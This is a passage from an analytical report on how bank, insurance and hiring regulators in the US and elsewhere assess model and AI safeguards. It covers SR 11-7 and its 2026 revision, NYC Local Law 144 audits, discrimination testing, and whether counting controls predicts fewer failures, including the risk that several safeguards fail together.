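The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk in April 2011. Bankers usually call it SR 11-7, its Federal Reserve number. It defines a model as a quantitative method that turns data into estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default. Model risk is the potential for harm when a bank bases decisions on a model that is wrong or misused.

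The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) names "effective challenge" as its guiding principle, meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and bring about changes. Challengers need an incentive to find faults, which is stronger when they work separately from the developers and when their pay rewards good criticism. They also need the technical skill to understand the model and enough standing in the bank that managers act on what they find.

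Much of this challenge takes place in validation, which checks that a model performs as expected. The people who validate a model should generally not have built it, use it or have a stake in whether it passes. But the guidance treats this separation as a means of getting honest reviews, and says that independence should be judged "by actions and outcomes". As evidence, a bank might point to models that it changed or withdrew after validators objected. If its validators had approved every model for five years, separate reporting lines would be weak evidence that they were independent.

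The AI Act's rules for notified bodies set conditions on who the assessors are, whereas effective challenge also depends on what the reviewers achieve. But effective challenge is still a form of organisational independence, and does not by itself show whether a bank's fraud filters miss the same payments.

### Checking predictions against results

Under the 2011 guidance, validators examine a model's design, monitor the model in use and compare its output with what happened. The guidance calls this comparison outcomes analysis. One form of it is back-testing, which uses data from a period that the developers did not use to build the model.

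Trading desks, for example, use value-at-risk models to estimate a loss that they should rarely exceed. If the bank expects to exceed that loss on 1% of days, it should see two or three such days in a year of 250 trading days, and twelve would suggest that the model underestimates risk. Under the international Basel capital rules, too many of these days can force a bank to hold more capital, which costs money. The guidance also tells banks to check whether the bad days cluster. Three in one week may mean that the model fails in certain market conditions, which the annual total would not reveal.

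Banks should also analyse overrides, the cases in which staff reject or change a model's output, and find out how those decisions turned out. Unlike a count of overrides, this can show whether the reviewers improved the results. If they consistently do, the model often needs revision, according to the guidance.

Another check, benchmarking, compares a model with an alternative model or data source. The 2011 guidance warned that a close match could give a bank "a false degree of comfort". The language model research described earlier supports that warning, since two models may agree by making the same mistake.

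All of this is evidence, often good evidence, of how well each safeguard works on its own. Outcomes analysis could also show how well the safeguards work together, where missed cases come to light later. Suppose a bank's fraud safeguards together stop 9,700 fraudulent payments in a year and customers report another 300 that went through. If there were no other frauds, the joint miss rate is 3%, and the bank can look up each safeguard's output for those 300 payments. This works less well for money laundering, where no customer has a reason to complain. The guidance does not call for such a calculation, but a bank that already does outcomes analysis would have much of the data.

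### Models that go wrong at the same time

The 2011 guidance also tells banks to consider model risk "in the aggregate", which depends on how models interact, whether they rely on common assumptions, data or methodologies, and anything else that could affect several of them at once. This is very close to what engineers call a common-cause failure.

Suppose a bank has one model for approving mortgages, another for valuing homes and a third for deciding how much capital to hold. All three assume that house prices never fall nationwide. In a national slump, the bank will have approved too many loans, overvalued the homes securing them and set aside too little capital. Validators who had tested each model on data from ten good years might have found nothing wrong with any of them.

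Senior managers report to the board on aggregate risk, and internal auditors assess whether the bank's framework can deal with it. A firm-wide inventory helps by recording where each model gets its inputs and which other models it contains. Developers should also evaluate how a model's results affect other models that use them.

However, the guidance does not set a test or a threshold for aggregate risk, and its detailed validation instructions, such as those for back-testing, mostly cover one model at a time. One bank could list its shared data sources, while another could change a shared assumption in every model at once and calculate the combined loss. The list is easier to produce, but an examiner would learn more from the second bank's calculation.

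### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's cover letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), numbers the new version SR 26-2. The new version also replaces a 2021 statement on models that banks use to detect money laundering. The OCC's bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the agency's handbook for examiners on the subject.

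The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* is much shorter. It keeps effective challenge, outcomes analysis and aggregate risk, but gives banks more discretion in applying them.

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Who validates a model | Generally people with no responsibility for it and no stake in the result | Structure matters less than the rigour of the review |
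| Periodic review | At least once a year | Timing depends on the model |
| Comparison with a benchmark | Suggested, with a warning about false comfort | Suggested, without the warning |
| Shared data and assumptions | Part of aggregate risk | Part of aggregate risk |
| Banks concerned | All, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Generative and agentic AI | No specific exclusion | Excluded |

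The new guidance also has less force. Supervisors will not criticize a bank just for departing from it, although they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

The change in scope matters most for AI safeguards. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The definition of a model also leaves out rule-based software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. The guidance would therefore cover neither part of a pattern list paired with a language-model filter, the combination that came closest to failing independently in Yang's tests. If a bank added a conventional statistical fraud detector, the guidance would cover only that one of the three safeguards. An analysis of aggregate risk that followed the guidance's definition would then have no other safeguard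 to compare it with.

These systems are still subject to supervision, even though the guidance excludes them. The same footnote says that a bank's general risk management should determine the controls for any tool outside the guidance, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell draws the same conclusion. But American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out many concerns about AI themselves, especially about agents. The agencies said in April that they would soon ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including generative AI. In July, the consulting firm CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

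### What examiners ask about generative AI

Tolomia (2026), in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*, reports that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now raise AI in every routine bank examination, with detailed questions about governance, vendors and kill switches (ways to shut a system down).

When an examiner asks about a kill switch, the bank can show a document to prove that the switch exists and stop an agent in a test to prove that it works. Neither shows whether the switch depends on another safeguard. If staff press the switch only after an automated monitor raises an alarm, nobody will press it when the monitor misses a problem. The bank could then list two safeguards but would have little more protection than the monitor gives by itself. The examiner could find this out by asking for a test in which the agent does something harmful that the monitor does not recognise.

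In November 2026, the OCC gave its examiners a framework for reviewing how banks use AI, mainly generative and agentic systems. The OCC (2026) groups sixteen topics, from permitted uses to cybersecurity, under six headings. It suggests that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow, even when the technology is simple. For instance, a basic rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. One heading, "Assurance", covers evidence that controls continue to operate effectively, not just that they exist.

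Some details of the OCC's framework could lead an examiner to find safeguards that might fail together. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, includes interdependencies in its list of factors that a bank may consider when it classifies an AI system's risk. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm, and internal reports may cover concentrations. A bank could reasonably report two filters that run on the same vendor's model as either an interdependency or a concentration.

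But the framework also links AI risk to bank-wide risk management "while not inferring any requirement to aggregate SI risk", where SI is the administration's new name for AI. This probably means only that banks need not calculate a separate total for AI risk, since examiners are also told not to treat AI as a risk category of its own. Even so, a bank could quote the phrase to an examiner who asked how often its AI safeguards fail together. The framework covers generative AI, unlike the US guidance that describes shared failures.

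The framework places no duties on banks. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Morrison Foerster still considers it a useful guide to what examiners may look at, and banks will probably use it to prepare for examinations.

### The 230 control objectives

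Banks also have a much longer list to work from. The Cyber Risk Institute, a non-profit coalition of financial firms and trade associations, released the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework in February 2026 with US Treasury support. It builds on the NIST AI RMF and adds 230 control objectives. Illinois Lawyer Now (2026) notes that the framework is voluntary and also meant for insurers, investment firms and their suppliers.

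A firm starts with a questionnaire that places it in one of four stages, according to how much it uses AI and for what. According to KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026), a firm at the "Initial" stage, with no AI in important decisions, has 21 objectives, while a firm at the "Embedded" stage, where AI makes autonomous decisions in critical functions, has all 230. KPMG is a consulting firm that contributed to the framework and sells related services. Each stage adds objectives to those of the stage before, as FTI Consulting's *Banking's AI Rulebook* explains.

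The number of objectives depends on how the firm uses AI, which is sensible because a small credit union with one chatbot does not need the same programme as a global bank. But the number does not depend on how much risk remains, and KPMG notes that the framework is not a risk assessment.

The objectives follow the four functions of the NIST framework:

| Function | Control objectives | Share |
|---|---|---|
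| Govern | 81 | 35% |
| Map | 47 | 20% |
| Measure | 59 | 26% |
| Manage | 43 | 19% |

The largest group concerns governance. KPMG quotes one of these objectives, GV-1.1.1, under which a firm identifies the laws and contracts that apply to its AI and builds them into its policies and operations. A register of laws and an updated policy would meet much of this objective, so most of the evidence would show that controls are present. The objective also includes verifying compliance as requirements change, but that would show whether the firm follows its rules, not how many harmful cases its safeguards miss.

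An objective's function does not determine what kind of evidence a firm will provide. A firm could answer an objective under Measure with a document showing that a test took place, or one under Manage with proof that its staff can shut down an agent within a minute. The framework's reference guide therefore has a lot of influence. It offers five example controls and four examples of evidence for each objective, or 1,150 controls and 920 examples of evidence in total. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's guide, *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*, says the reference guide is more than 400 pages long and advises auditors to pay close attention to it.

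The matrix places each objective under one NIST subcategory and links it to a risk statement. An objective to test all of a system's safeguards together would fit well under Measure 2.6, which covers residual risk. But the matrix, like a Statement of Applicability, treats each item separately, so its format does not prompt a bank to compare the cases its input filters missed with those its output filters missed.

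The format may also spread. The Cyber Risk Institute has urged the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, to cite the framework in its report on sound practices for AI. The institute argues that firms need a way to turn general principles into daily control objectives. Its letter also lists safeguards such as validating a system's output and restricting what the system may do. Firms could test these safeguards on the same cases, and the FSB could recommend such tests in its report.

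### Rules in other countries

CRA finds that countries increasingly differ in how they supervise models and AI. The main difference here is that the US agencies exclude generative AI, while Britain, Canada and Singapore do not.

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, has applied its supervisory statement SS1/23 since May 2024 to banks that use their own models to calculate capital requirements. One of the statement's five principles is independent validation. Its definition of a model covers systems whose output is not a number. The PRA also expects a bank's model inventory to help identify how models depend on each other.

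Canada's Guideline E-23 takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers insurers as well as banks. Its definition of a model includes AI, so a bank in Toronto will have to treat a language-model filter as part of its model risk, which a bank in New York does not have to do.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines specifically on AI in November 2025, covering generative AI and agents. Under the proposal, a financial firm would keep an inventory of its AI and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. Rating reliance could draw attention to safeguards, because a firm relies more on an AI system when nothing else would catch its mistakes. To rate reliance properly, the firm would have to know whether its other safeguards catch those mistakes.

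None of these documents sets a joint miss rate. An examiner could still use their inventories to see which systems share a supplier or data, and so which safeguards are most worth testing together.

### When many firms use the same supplier

Financial stability authorities worry about shared failures on a larger scale. In a November 2024 report, the FSB said the main ways AI could make the financial system more fragile include dependence on a small number of AI suppliers and AI systems that push many investors towards the same trades. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that a weakness in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks.

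Filters at different banks can fail together, just as filters within one firm can. If forty banks buy a fraud filter from one supplier, a criminal who finds a way past it at one bank can try it at the other thirty-nine. Even if each bank tested the filter properly and found an acceptable miss rate, they could all suffer losses in the same week. No bank can see this shared dependence from its own records, but a supervisor can collect supplier names from all of them.

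The OCC has also raised the concern that consolidation among suppliers to community banks, including suppliers of AI tools, gives those suppliers less reason to innovate and leaves small banks with less bargaining power. Consolidation also creates shared blind spots, which better contracts would not remove. The agency proposed guidance on third-party risk in September 2026, according to its *2026 Bulletins* (2026) list. The final version could require banks to find out which underlying models their suppliers use.

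Having more suppliers would help less than expected, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. To find out how exposed the banks are, a supervisor would have to run the same test cases through the banks' systems and compare which cases each one misses.

### What US insurance regulators collect

US states regulate insurance, and their regulators coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). Under the NAIC's model bulletin of December 2023, which about half the states have adopted, insurers should have a written programme for using AI responsibly that covers governance, risk management, internal audit and suppliers. The bulletin also lists the documents a regulator may request in an investigation, and encourages insurers to test for errors and bias.

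An insurer can satisfy much of this by showing that controls exist, so a regulator still has to read the test results to find out whether, for example, a claims model treats customers correctly.

The NAIC has also drafted an AI Systems Evaluation Tool, a set of questionnaires for examiners. Twelve states agreed to try it out in a pilot that was due to run until September 2026. It has four parts:

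- how many AI systems the insurer uses, and for what
- how the insurer governs them
- details of its high-risk systems
- the data that the systems use.

The part on governance comes in two versions, a narrative and a checklist. The checklist makes insurers easier to compare but encourages answers that only confirm a control exists. The part on high-risk systems is more promising because it lets an examiner ask how a particular system was tested.

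### Testing for unfair discrimination

Colorado and New York come closer to measuring harm. A 2021 Colorado law prohibits insurers from using outside consumer data (such as credit histories and shopping habits), or algorithms that rely on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and other characteristics. Under the law, a difference between groups is unfair only if it is disproportionately negative for one group and exceeds what the insurer can reasonably justify by factors such as expected losses.

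Colorado's governance rule requires insurers to document their tests for discrimination, the results, and what they did about those results. It began with life insurers in 2023 and now also covers car and health insurers. A more detailed draft rule from September 2023 would require life insurers to estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses, since insurers usually do not record it, and then compare approval rates after allowing for factors such as age and tobacco use. If a group's approval rate was at least five percentage points lower and the difference was statistically significant, the insurer would have to test which variables were responsible.

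New York's Department of Financial Services published a circular letter on underwriting and pricing in July 2024. The department expects insurers to look first for a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group. If they find one, they should establish whether there is a legitimate, lawful and fair reason for it, and then search for a less discriminatory alternative that meets the same business need. The letter suggests several statistics for the first step but does not set a pass mark.

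One of those statistics, the adverse impact ratio, divides one group's rate of favourable outcomes by another's. If a life insurer approves 90% of white applicants and 81% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.9. This nine-percentage-point gap would trigger further tests under the Colorado draft if it were statistically significant and remained that large after the adjustments.

These tests come closer than anything else in this section to showing how well safeguards work together. Suppose an insurer removes postcodes from its data, has an actuary review the model's variables and has an underwriter check every rejection. All three measures might miss that one type of shopping data closely tracks race. A checklist would show three controls in place, but comparing final approval rates across racial groups could still reveal a gap, because those rates reflect whatever got past all three.

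However, a gap in approval rates does not show which measure failed or how much each one contributed. Equal approval rates can also hide many wrong rejections if they occur at the same rate in both groups. Small insurers may not have enough data, since a five-point gap would be barely distinguishable from chance if one group had only 200 applicants. Estimating race from names and addresses adds more error.

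Group comparisons are also hard to use for other kinds of harm. An insurer can compare rejections across groups without deciding whether each one was right. But an insurer that wants to know how often its chatbot gives dangerous advice has no second group to compare with, so someone has to judge each answer.

### Europe's insurance supervisor

The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) published an opinion on AI governance in August 2025. Under the EU AI Act, AI that assesses risk or sets prices for individual customers in life and health insurance is high-risk. EIOPA's opinion covers insurers' other AI systems, such as those that price car insurance or handle claims, unless the Act bans them or treats them as high-risk. It explains to national supervisors how existing insurance law applies to these systems and creates no new duties.

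The opinion covers subjects including fairness, data quality, record-keeping, explainability and human oversight, and says insurers should do more where the risk is greater. It also allows complementary measures, so an insurer that cannot fully explain a claims model's decisions can compensate with guardrails or closer human oversight.

That kind of trade is reasonable if the added measure catches what the missing one would have caught. But a claims handler who cannot see why the model rejected a claim may struggle to tell a wrong rejection from a right one, so the lack of explanation that made closer oversight necessary can also make it less effective. A supervisor could test this by planting errors in the handler's work and counting how many the handler corrects. EIOPA's opinion allows such a test but does not require it.

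### Supervisors' questions and firms' paperwork

Bank supervisors' questions are better than much of the paperwork. An examiner who reads the aggregate-risk principle carefully can ask a bank which of its conventional models would fail together and what that would cost. For generative AI, the examiner must rely on general risk management but can still request a test of the whole system. Banks' files are strongest on individual models because validation reports and back-tests contain real results. The 230 objectives will probably add mostly documents about single controls, unless banks choose more demanding evidence than required.

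Requirements vary more in insurance. Regulators in Colorado and New York can ask how applicants fared after all safeguards were applied, and a well-kept file will contain the answer, but only for discrimination. The NAIC bulletin and EIOPA's opinion give supervisors grounds to ask for test results on other harms, but an insurer can fill most of its file with descriptions of how it governs AI. If an examiner wants to know how many wrongful claim rejections get past both the model's checks and the human reviewer, the insurer will probably have to run a new test.

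## Does having more controls predict fewer failures?

The best US evidence on workplace safety suggests that certified firms have fewer injuries, partly because safer firms seek certification and partly because certification helps. No one appears to have measured the link between controls and failures for AI. The closest thing to a test is a New York City law that requires audits of hiring software, but many of those audits are incomplete or reveal little about how employers use the software.

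### The case for counting

An auditor can confirm in a few minutes that a firm has an incident plan and an output filter, but measuring how often the firm's safeguards all miss the same harmful case takes many test cases and someone to judge the results. Evidence that controls exist is also easy to compare. If forty suppliers fill in the same form, a customer can see at once which of them have no incident plan, but can't fairly rank their miss rates if each supplier used different test cases.

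Yes-or-no items are also harder to dispute. A firm can argue for months about whether a 3% miss rate is acceptable or whether the test cases were realistic, but a violation is much harder to contest if its contract required a log and it didn't keep one.

Counting controls can expose organisations that lack the basics. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Navigating AI Compliance, Part 1* examines 11 past compliance failures in fields such as nuclear power and finance. In some, leaders had never established the necessary policies, and a checklist would probably catch many failures of that kind. But the report also describes failures in which an employee ignores a procedure or an automated system doesn't work as intended. A checklist is much less likely to catch these, because the procedure and the system both exist.

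A count of controls might be useful even if the controls prevented no failures. If careful firms tend to have more controls, a regulator could use the count to decide which firms to inspect first. But making careless firms add controls helps only if the controls reduce failures, so studies have to separate the effect of certification from selection, which is the tendency of better firms to seek certification.

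### Do certified organisations do better?

Suppose certified factories have three injuries a year per 100 workers and uncertified ones have five. If the certified factories already had four before they applied, half the gap comes from selection. The other half may be an effect of certification, provided injuries at similar uncertified factories didn't fall over the same period.

In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) combined records from some of the world's largest certification companies with US government injury data to study OHSAS 18001, a workplace safety standard that ISO 45001 has since replaced. Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones that didn't, and had fewer still afterwards.

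That is encouraging for ISO/IEC 42001, because an OHSAS 18001 certificate doesn't require a particular level of performance either, as a speaker for a certification company points out in LRQA's *The Future in Focus*.

Results from other countries are less favourable. Among 5,147 Spanish firms, certification was only loosely related to accident rates. It was also more common in industries with worse records, a selection effect in the opposite direction that could make certification look less effective than it is. At six Iranian companies, injuries were not clearly lower in the years when the companies were certified, but a sample this small could easily miss a modest effect.

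Workplace injuries are also easier to notice than many AI failures. A factory manager who sees hand injuries rise can change a machine guard and check whether the number falls. An employer whose software wrongly rejects a good applicant may never find out, so managers following the same process have less to learn from.

Some research on ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, measures what investors think. *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value* found that share prices rose more than expected after 111 announcements of certification. This doesn't show that breaches fell. Investors may have expected fewer breaches, or more customers to buy from a certified firm.

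Research on ISO 9001, the quality management standard, has a similar problem. *Does personal data protection matter for ISO 9001 certification and firm performance?* (2023) studied 96 certified and uncertified listed companies and compared changes over time, which helps address selection bias. But it measured business performance, and a company can become more profitable without making fewer defective products.

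Companies that sell certification sometimes ignore the question of selection. PECB's *No ISO 27001 certified companies among largest data breaches 2014 2015* promotes the standard by noting that no certified firms appear on a list of large breaches. By its figures, only about 24,000 companies worldwide held the certificate at the end of 2014. If 5% of the companies at risk of a large breach were certified and certification had no effect, a list of ten breached companies would include no certified ones about 60% of the time.

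These studies also compare organisations with and without a certificate, so they can't show whether fifty controls are better than forty. Cyber insurers are better placed to find out, because they ask applicants which security controls they have and later see which of them file claims. But applicants usually describe their own controls, and a firm that requires a second login step on every account probably also has more security staff. An insurer setting a price may not care which of these differences prevents losses, as long as the answers predict claims, but a regulator deciding which control to make compulsory needs to know. It would learn more by comparing firms that added one control because their insurer insisted on it with similar firms that didn't.

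### An AI audit law in use

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, gives some idea of what happens when a government requires AI audits. It covers software that largely determines whom an employer hires or promotes. Each year, the employer must have an independent auditor calculate impact ratios, which compare results for each sex and race with those for the most favoured group. New York's insurance regulator suggests similar ratios. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that it uses the software.

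The law therefore requires a measurement, which most checklists don't, but it doesn't set a minimum result. Under the four-fifths rule in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply with Local Law 144, although the result might help someone sue the employer under other laws. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules largely let auditors decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

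Even finding out who had complied was difficult. Evidence that a control is present is easy to collect only if the checker knows who has to provide it and where to look. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their software is covered, and outsiders can't see how much they rely on it. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

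For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 published reports, many more than *Null Compliance* covered. Of these audits, 53% included at least one impact ratio below 0.8, while *Null Compliance* found only nine such ratios among 386. The two findings are compatible because one audit contains many ratios, and a single low one puts it in the 53%.

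Many of the ratios could be wrong. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the law lets auditors leave those people out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how low each ratio could go if everyone with missing data belonged to the group in question and the software had rejected them all:

lowest possible selection rate = selected applicants / (known applicants + applicants with missing data)

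Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 Black applicants and half of all white applicants, so the ratio of their selection rates is 1. If another 50 applicants didn't state their race, and all of them were Black and rejected, the rate for Black applicants falls to 50/150, or 33%, and the ratio falls to 0.67. On this assumption, 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could check might be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. If the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the share would be 28%.

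Some audits did not use real applicants. The law allows test data when an employer has too little data of its own, and 16% of the reports relied on it. In at least one, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores will usually be about equal across groups, however the software scores real applicants.

### What the city's checks missed

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the city's AI hiring law, mainly by responding to complaints. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called this enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about hiring software never reached the department.

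The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the possible violations concerned matters such as data, methods, the auditor's independence and public posting. All 32 companies had published something, so the comparison doesn't show how many others should have published an audit and didn't.

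The department said it saw no evidence of widespread violations and blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to consult the city's technology office more often. But Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells these audits, report that the department declined to fully investigate the possible violations or to set up a process for finding others without a complaint.

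Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has gained money, staff and a data analysis division, and that its new commissioner has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. With more technical staff, the department could check whether an audit's data match the way an employer uses its software, which matters more than whether the audit is posted online.

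### A vendor that passed on average

A hiring tool can pass several sound-looking checks and still treat a group badly, as the experience of the hiring-software company pymetrics shows. Applicants played online games, and pymetrics' models used the results to decide whom to recommend. The company tried to remove bias from each model before use. In a study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and confirmed that the company had built them to avoid adverse impact. Pymetrics' own researchers had compared selection rates across all applications and found no difference large enough to prompt legal scrutiny.

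Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained the company's data on about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers. They confirmed the overall result, finding that the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But US guidelines assess discrimination job by job, and when the researchers did the same, they found adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of the 772 positions with enough data. Those positions received about 26% of Black applicants' applications.

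Pooling selection rates across jobs can hide bias because favourable and unfavourable results cancel out. Suppose a tool selects 60% of Black applicants for warehouse jobs and 30% for finance jobs, and 50% of white applicants for each. If each group applies equally often to both kinds of job, the pooled rates are 45% for Black applicants and 50% for white applicants, a ratio of 0.9. In finance alone, the ratio is 0.6. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, estimates that 40,000 more applications from Black and Asian candidates would have advanced if the models had recommended them at the same rate as those from the most favoured group.

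The data run from 2018 to 2022, before Local Law 144 took effect, so they do not show that an audit under the law missed this bias. But the law lets auditors pool data from different jobs and employers, so an audit could miss the same pattern. Also, only about 40% of applicants stated their race, and a ratio below 0.8 is grounds for investigation, not proof of illegal discrimination.

Bommasani and colleagues also found that 4% of the applicants who applied to ten positions got no recommendation for any of them, more than if the models had decided independently. Even a good audit of each model would miss this pattern. Applicants would need to send 25 applications to bring the chance of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the models decided independently. Shared software is one likely reason, since 42 of the models screened applicants for more than one company. Another is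 that some applicants may suit fewer jobs, just as some harmful cases are hard for every filter.

### How true items add up to a misleading count

An inspector could check an employer's compliance with Local Law 144 by asking whether an auditor tested the software in the past year, whether the auditor was independent, whether the employer posted the audit summary, and whether it notified candidates. An employer whose audit used random scores could truthfully answer yes to all four questions.

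One reason is that a count gives every item the same weight. In 86% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date the employer first used the software, which the law requires employers to publish. On a checklist, that omission counts the same as having no meaningful test data. Weighting the items would help, but it requires knowing how much each one reduces harm, and counting is attractive largely because it doesn't require that knowledge.

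People who write compliance checklists also tend to choose items that are easy to prove, even when a harder check would help more in judging the risk. An inspector can see whether an employer posted its audit summary by looking at a web page. To learn whether the audit reflects the employer's own hiring, the inspector needs the underlying data, the score an applicant needs to advance, and someone who understands both.

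Many items can also share one weakness. If half of the applicants don't state their race, every racial impact ratio in the audit depends on the same incomplete data, so ten reassuring ratios are not ten separate pieces of evidence. The same can happen across companies. Gerchick and colleagues think it likely that audit reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington for tools from the vendor HireVue included results from the same analyses. The law's pooling rule may allow this, but a city official who counted four companies' reports could be counting one set of calculations, and any mistakes in it, four times.

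### Why audits drift towards paperwork

*Null Compliance* calculates that breaking Local Law 144 could cost an employer at most about $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day. Publishing an audit with low impact ratios could lead to a discrimination case that costs much more, so a cautious lawyer might advise an employer not to publish a bad result. Auditors said in interviews that some clients had paid for audits of software covered by the law and then declined to publish them.

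If employers mostly publish good results, the published audits will make hiring software look fairer than it is, and more audits won't correct this bias. A regulator could reduce it by collecting every result directly and by giving employers some legal protection while they fix what the audit found.

A certificate can benefit a company even if it doesn't prevent any failures. In an online experiment with 202 people, *The Effects of ISO 27001 Certificate and CSR Performance on Investors’ Responses* found that investors reacted less badly to a data breach if the company held an independently issued certificate. A company that expects this benefit has a reason to get the certificate as cheaply as possible. It gains little from a tougher audit if investors can't distinguish it from an easier one.

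Auditors also have little to gain from a test that their clients may fail, especially when those clients pay for the audit. Gerchick and colleagues describe one auditor that marked tools as having "passed" various standards even when most applicants' demographic data were missing. They found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool. The auditor may have been lenient, or employers may have chosen not to publish failed audits, but readers can't tell which from the published audits.

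Regulators also contribute to the drift. An official with many files and few technical staff can check dates and signatures quickly, so firms learn to get those right. The New York department made only one finding among 32 companies, which suggests that such reviews may catch little.

### AI controls and AI incidents

Much of the research on AI frameworks examines what the documents require. For *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025), five researchers reviewed the NIST AI RMF, a British data protection toolkit and an EU checklist for trustworthy AI line by line. They identified 136 security concerns, such as vague instructions and unenforceable controls, and estimated how likely and how serious each was. By their measure, the NIST framework left 69% of the identified risks unaddressed.

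That percentage describes expert judgments about a text, not the security of organisations that follow it. A firm might fill the text's gaps with its own safeguards, or follow a better text badly. The study notes that many organisations assume compliance will protect them, and that nobody has fully tested this assumption. The coded incidents in *The CASE Framework* can't be used to test it either, because they don't include comparable organisations without incidents.

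A sound study would record which controls a large group of organisations had on a given date, then count their AI incidents over the following years. It would have to allow for how much each organisation used AI, since a bank with 300 systems will have more incidents than a shop with one chatbot. It would also have to account for selection bias, for example by following organisations that added controls because a new law or a large customer required them.

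Incidents would be harder to count than controls, because an organisation with good logs and an easy way for staff to report problems will discover more of its own failures. Better controls could therefore lead to more recorded incidents even as the true number falls. Researchers could partly avoid this by using failures found without the organisation's help, such as those reported by customers or revealed by harmful cases that outside testers plant in advance.

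## How do other safety rules require independence to be shown?

In process safety, nuclear power and aviation, engineers who rely on several safeguards generally have to show that a single cause won't disable them all. If they can't, the safeguards get less credit or none. Financial auditors don't have to show that a company's controls are independent, but they start from the errors that could get past those controls, so the company gains little by listing more controls.

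### Two alarms, one sensor

Chemical plants often use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to decide whether a hazard has enough safeguards. The method spread after a 2001 book from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE). According to AIChE's *LOPA*, analysts take one cause and one consequence at a time and check whether the safeguards between them bring the risk within the company's limit.

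A safeguard earns credit only if it is an independent protection layer. Engineers Ireland, a professional body, gives four conditions:

- **Specific**: it prevents the particular event under study.
- **Independent**: the performance of other safeguards doesn't affect it.
- **Dependable**: it reduces the risk by as much as the analysts assume.
- **Auditable**: staff can inspect and maintain it.

The layer must also be independent of whatever starts the event. GE's *Safeguards and IPLs* gives the example of a high-pressure vessel in which a controller closes a valve if the liquid level falls too low. If the controller fails, escaping pressure could rupture equipment downstream. A low-level alarm counts as an independent layer because it has its own connections to the vessel and its own control hardware, so it still works if the controller fails.

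Suppose the controller fails once in ten years, and the company tolerates one rupture in 1,000 years. The plant has two alarms, each with its own operator, and each alarm and operator together fail to prevent a rupture one time in ten. The expected number of ruptures per year depends on what the alarms share:

| Sensors | Credits | Ruptures per year |
|---|---|---|
| Each alarm has its own | 2 | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 |
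| The alarms share one | 1 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 |
| The alarms and the controller share one | 0 | 0.1 |

Only the first design meets the company's limit. With either of the others, the plant has to add a layer with its own sensor, such as an automatic shut-off valve, or change the process. An inventory of controls would show two alarms in all three cases.

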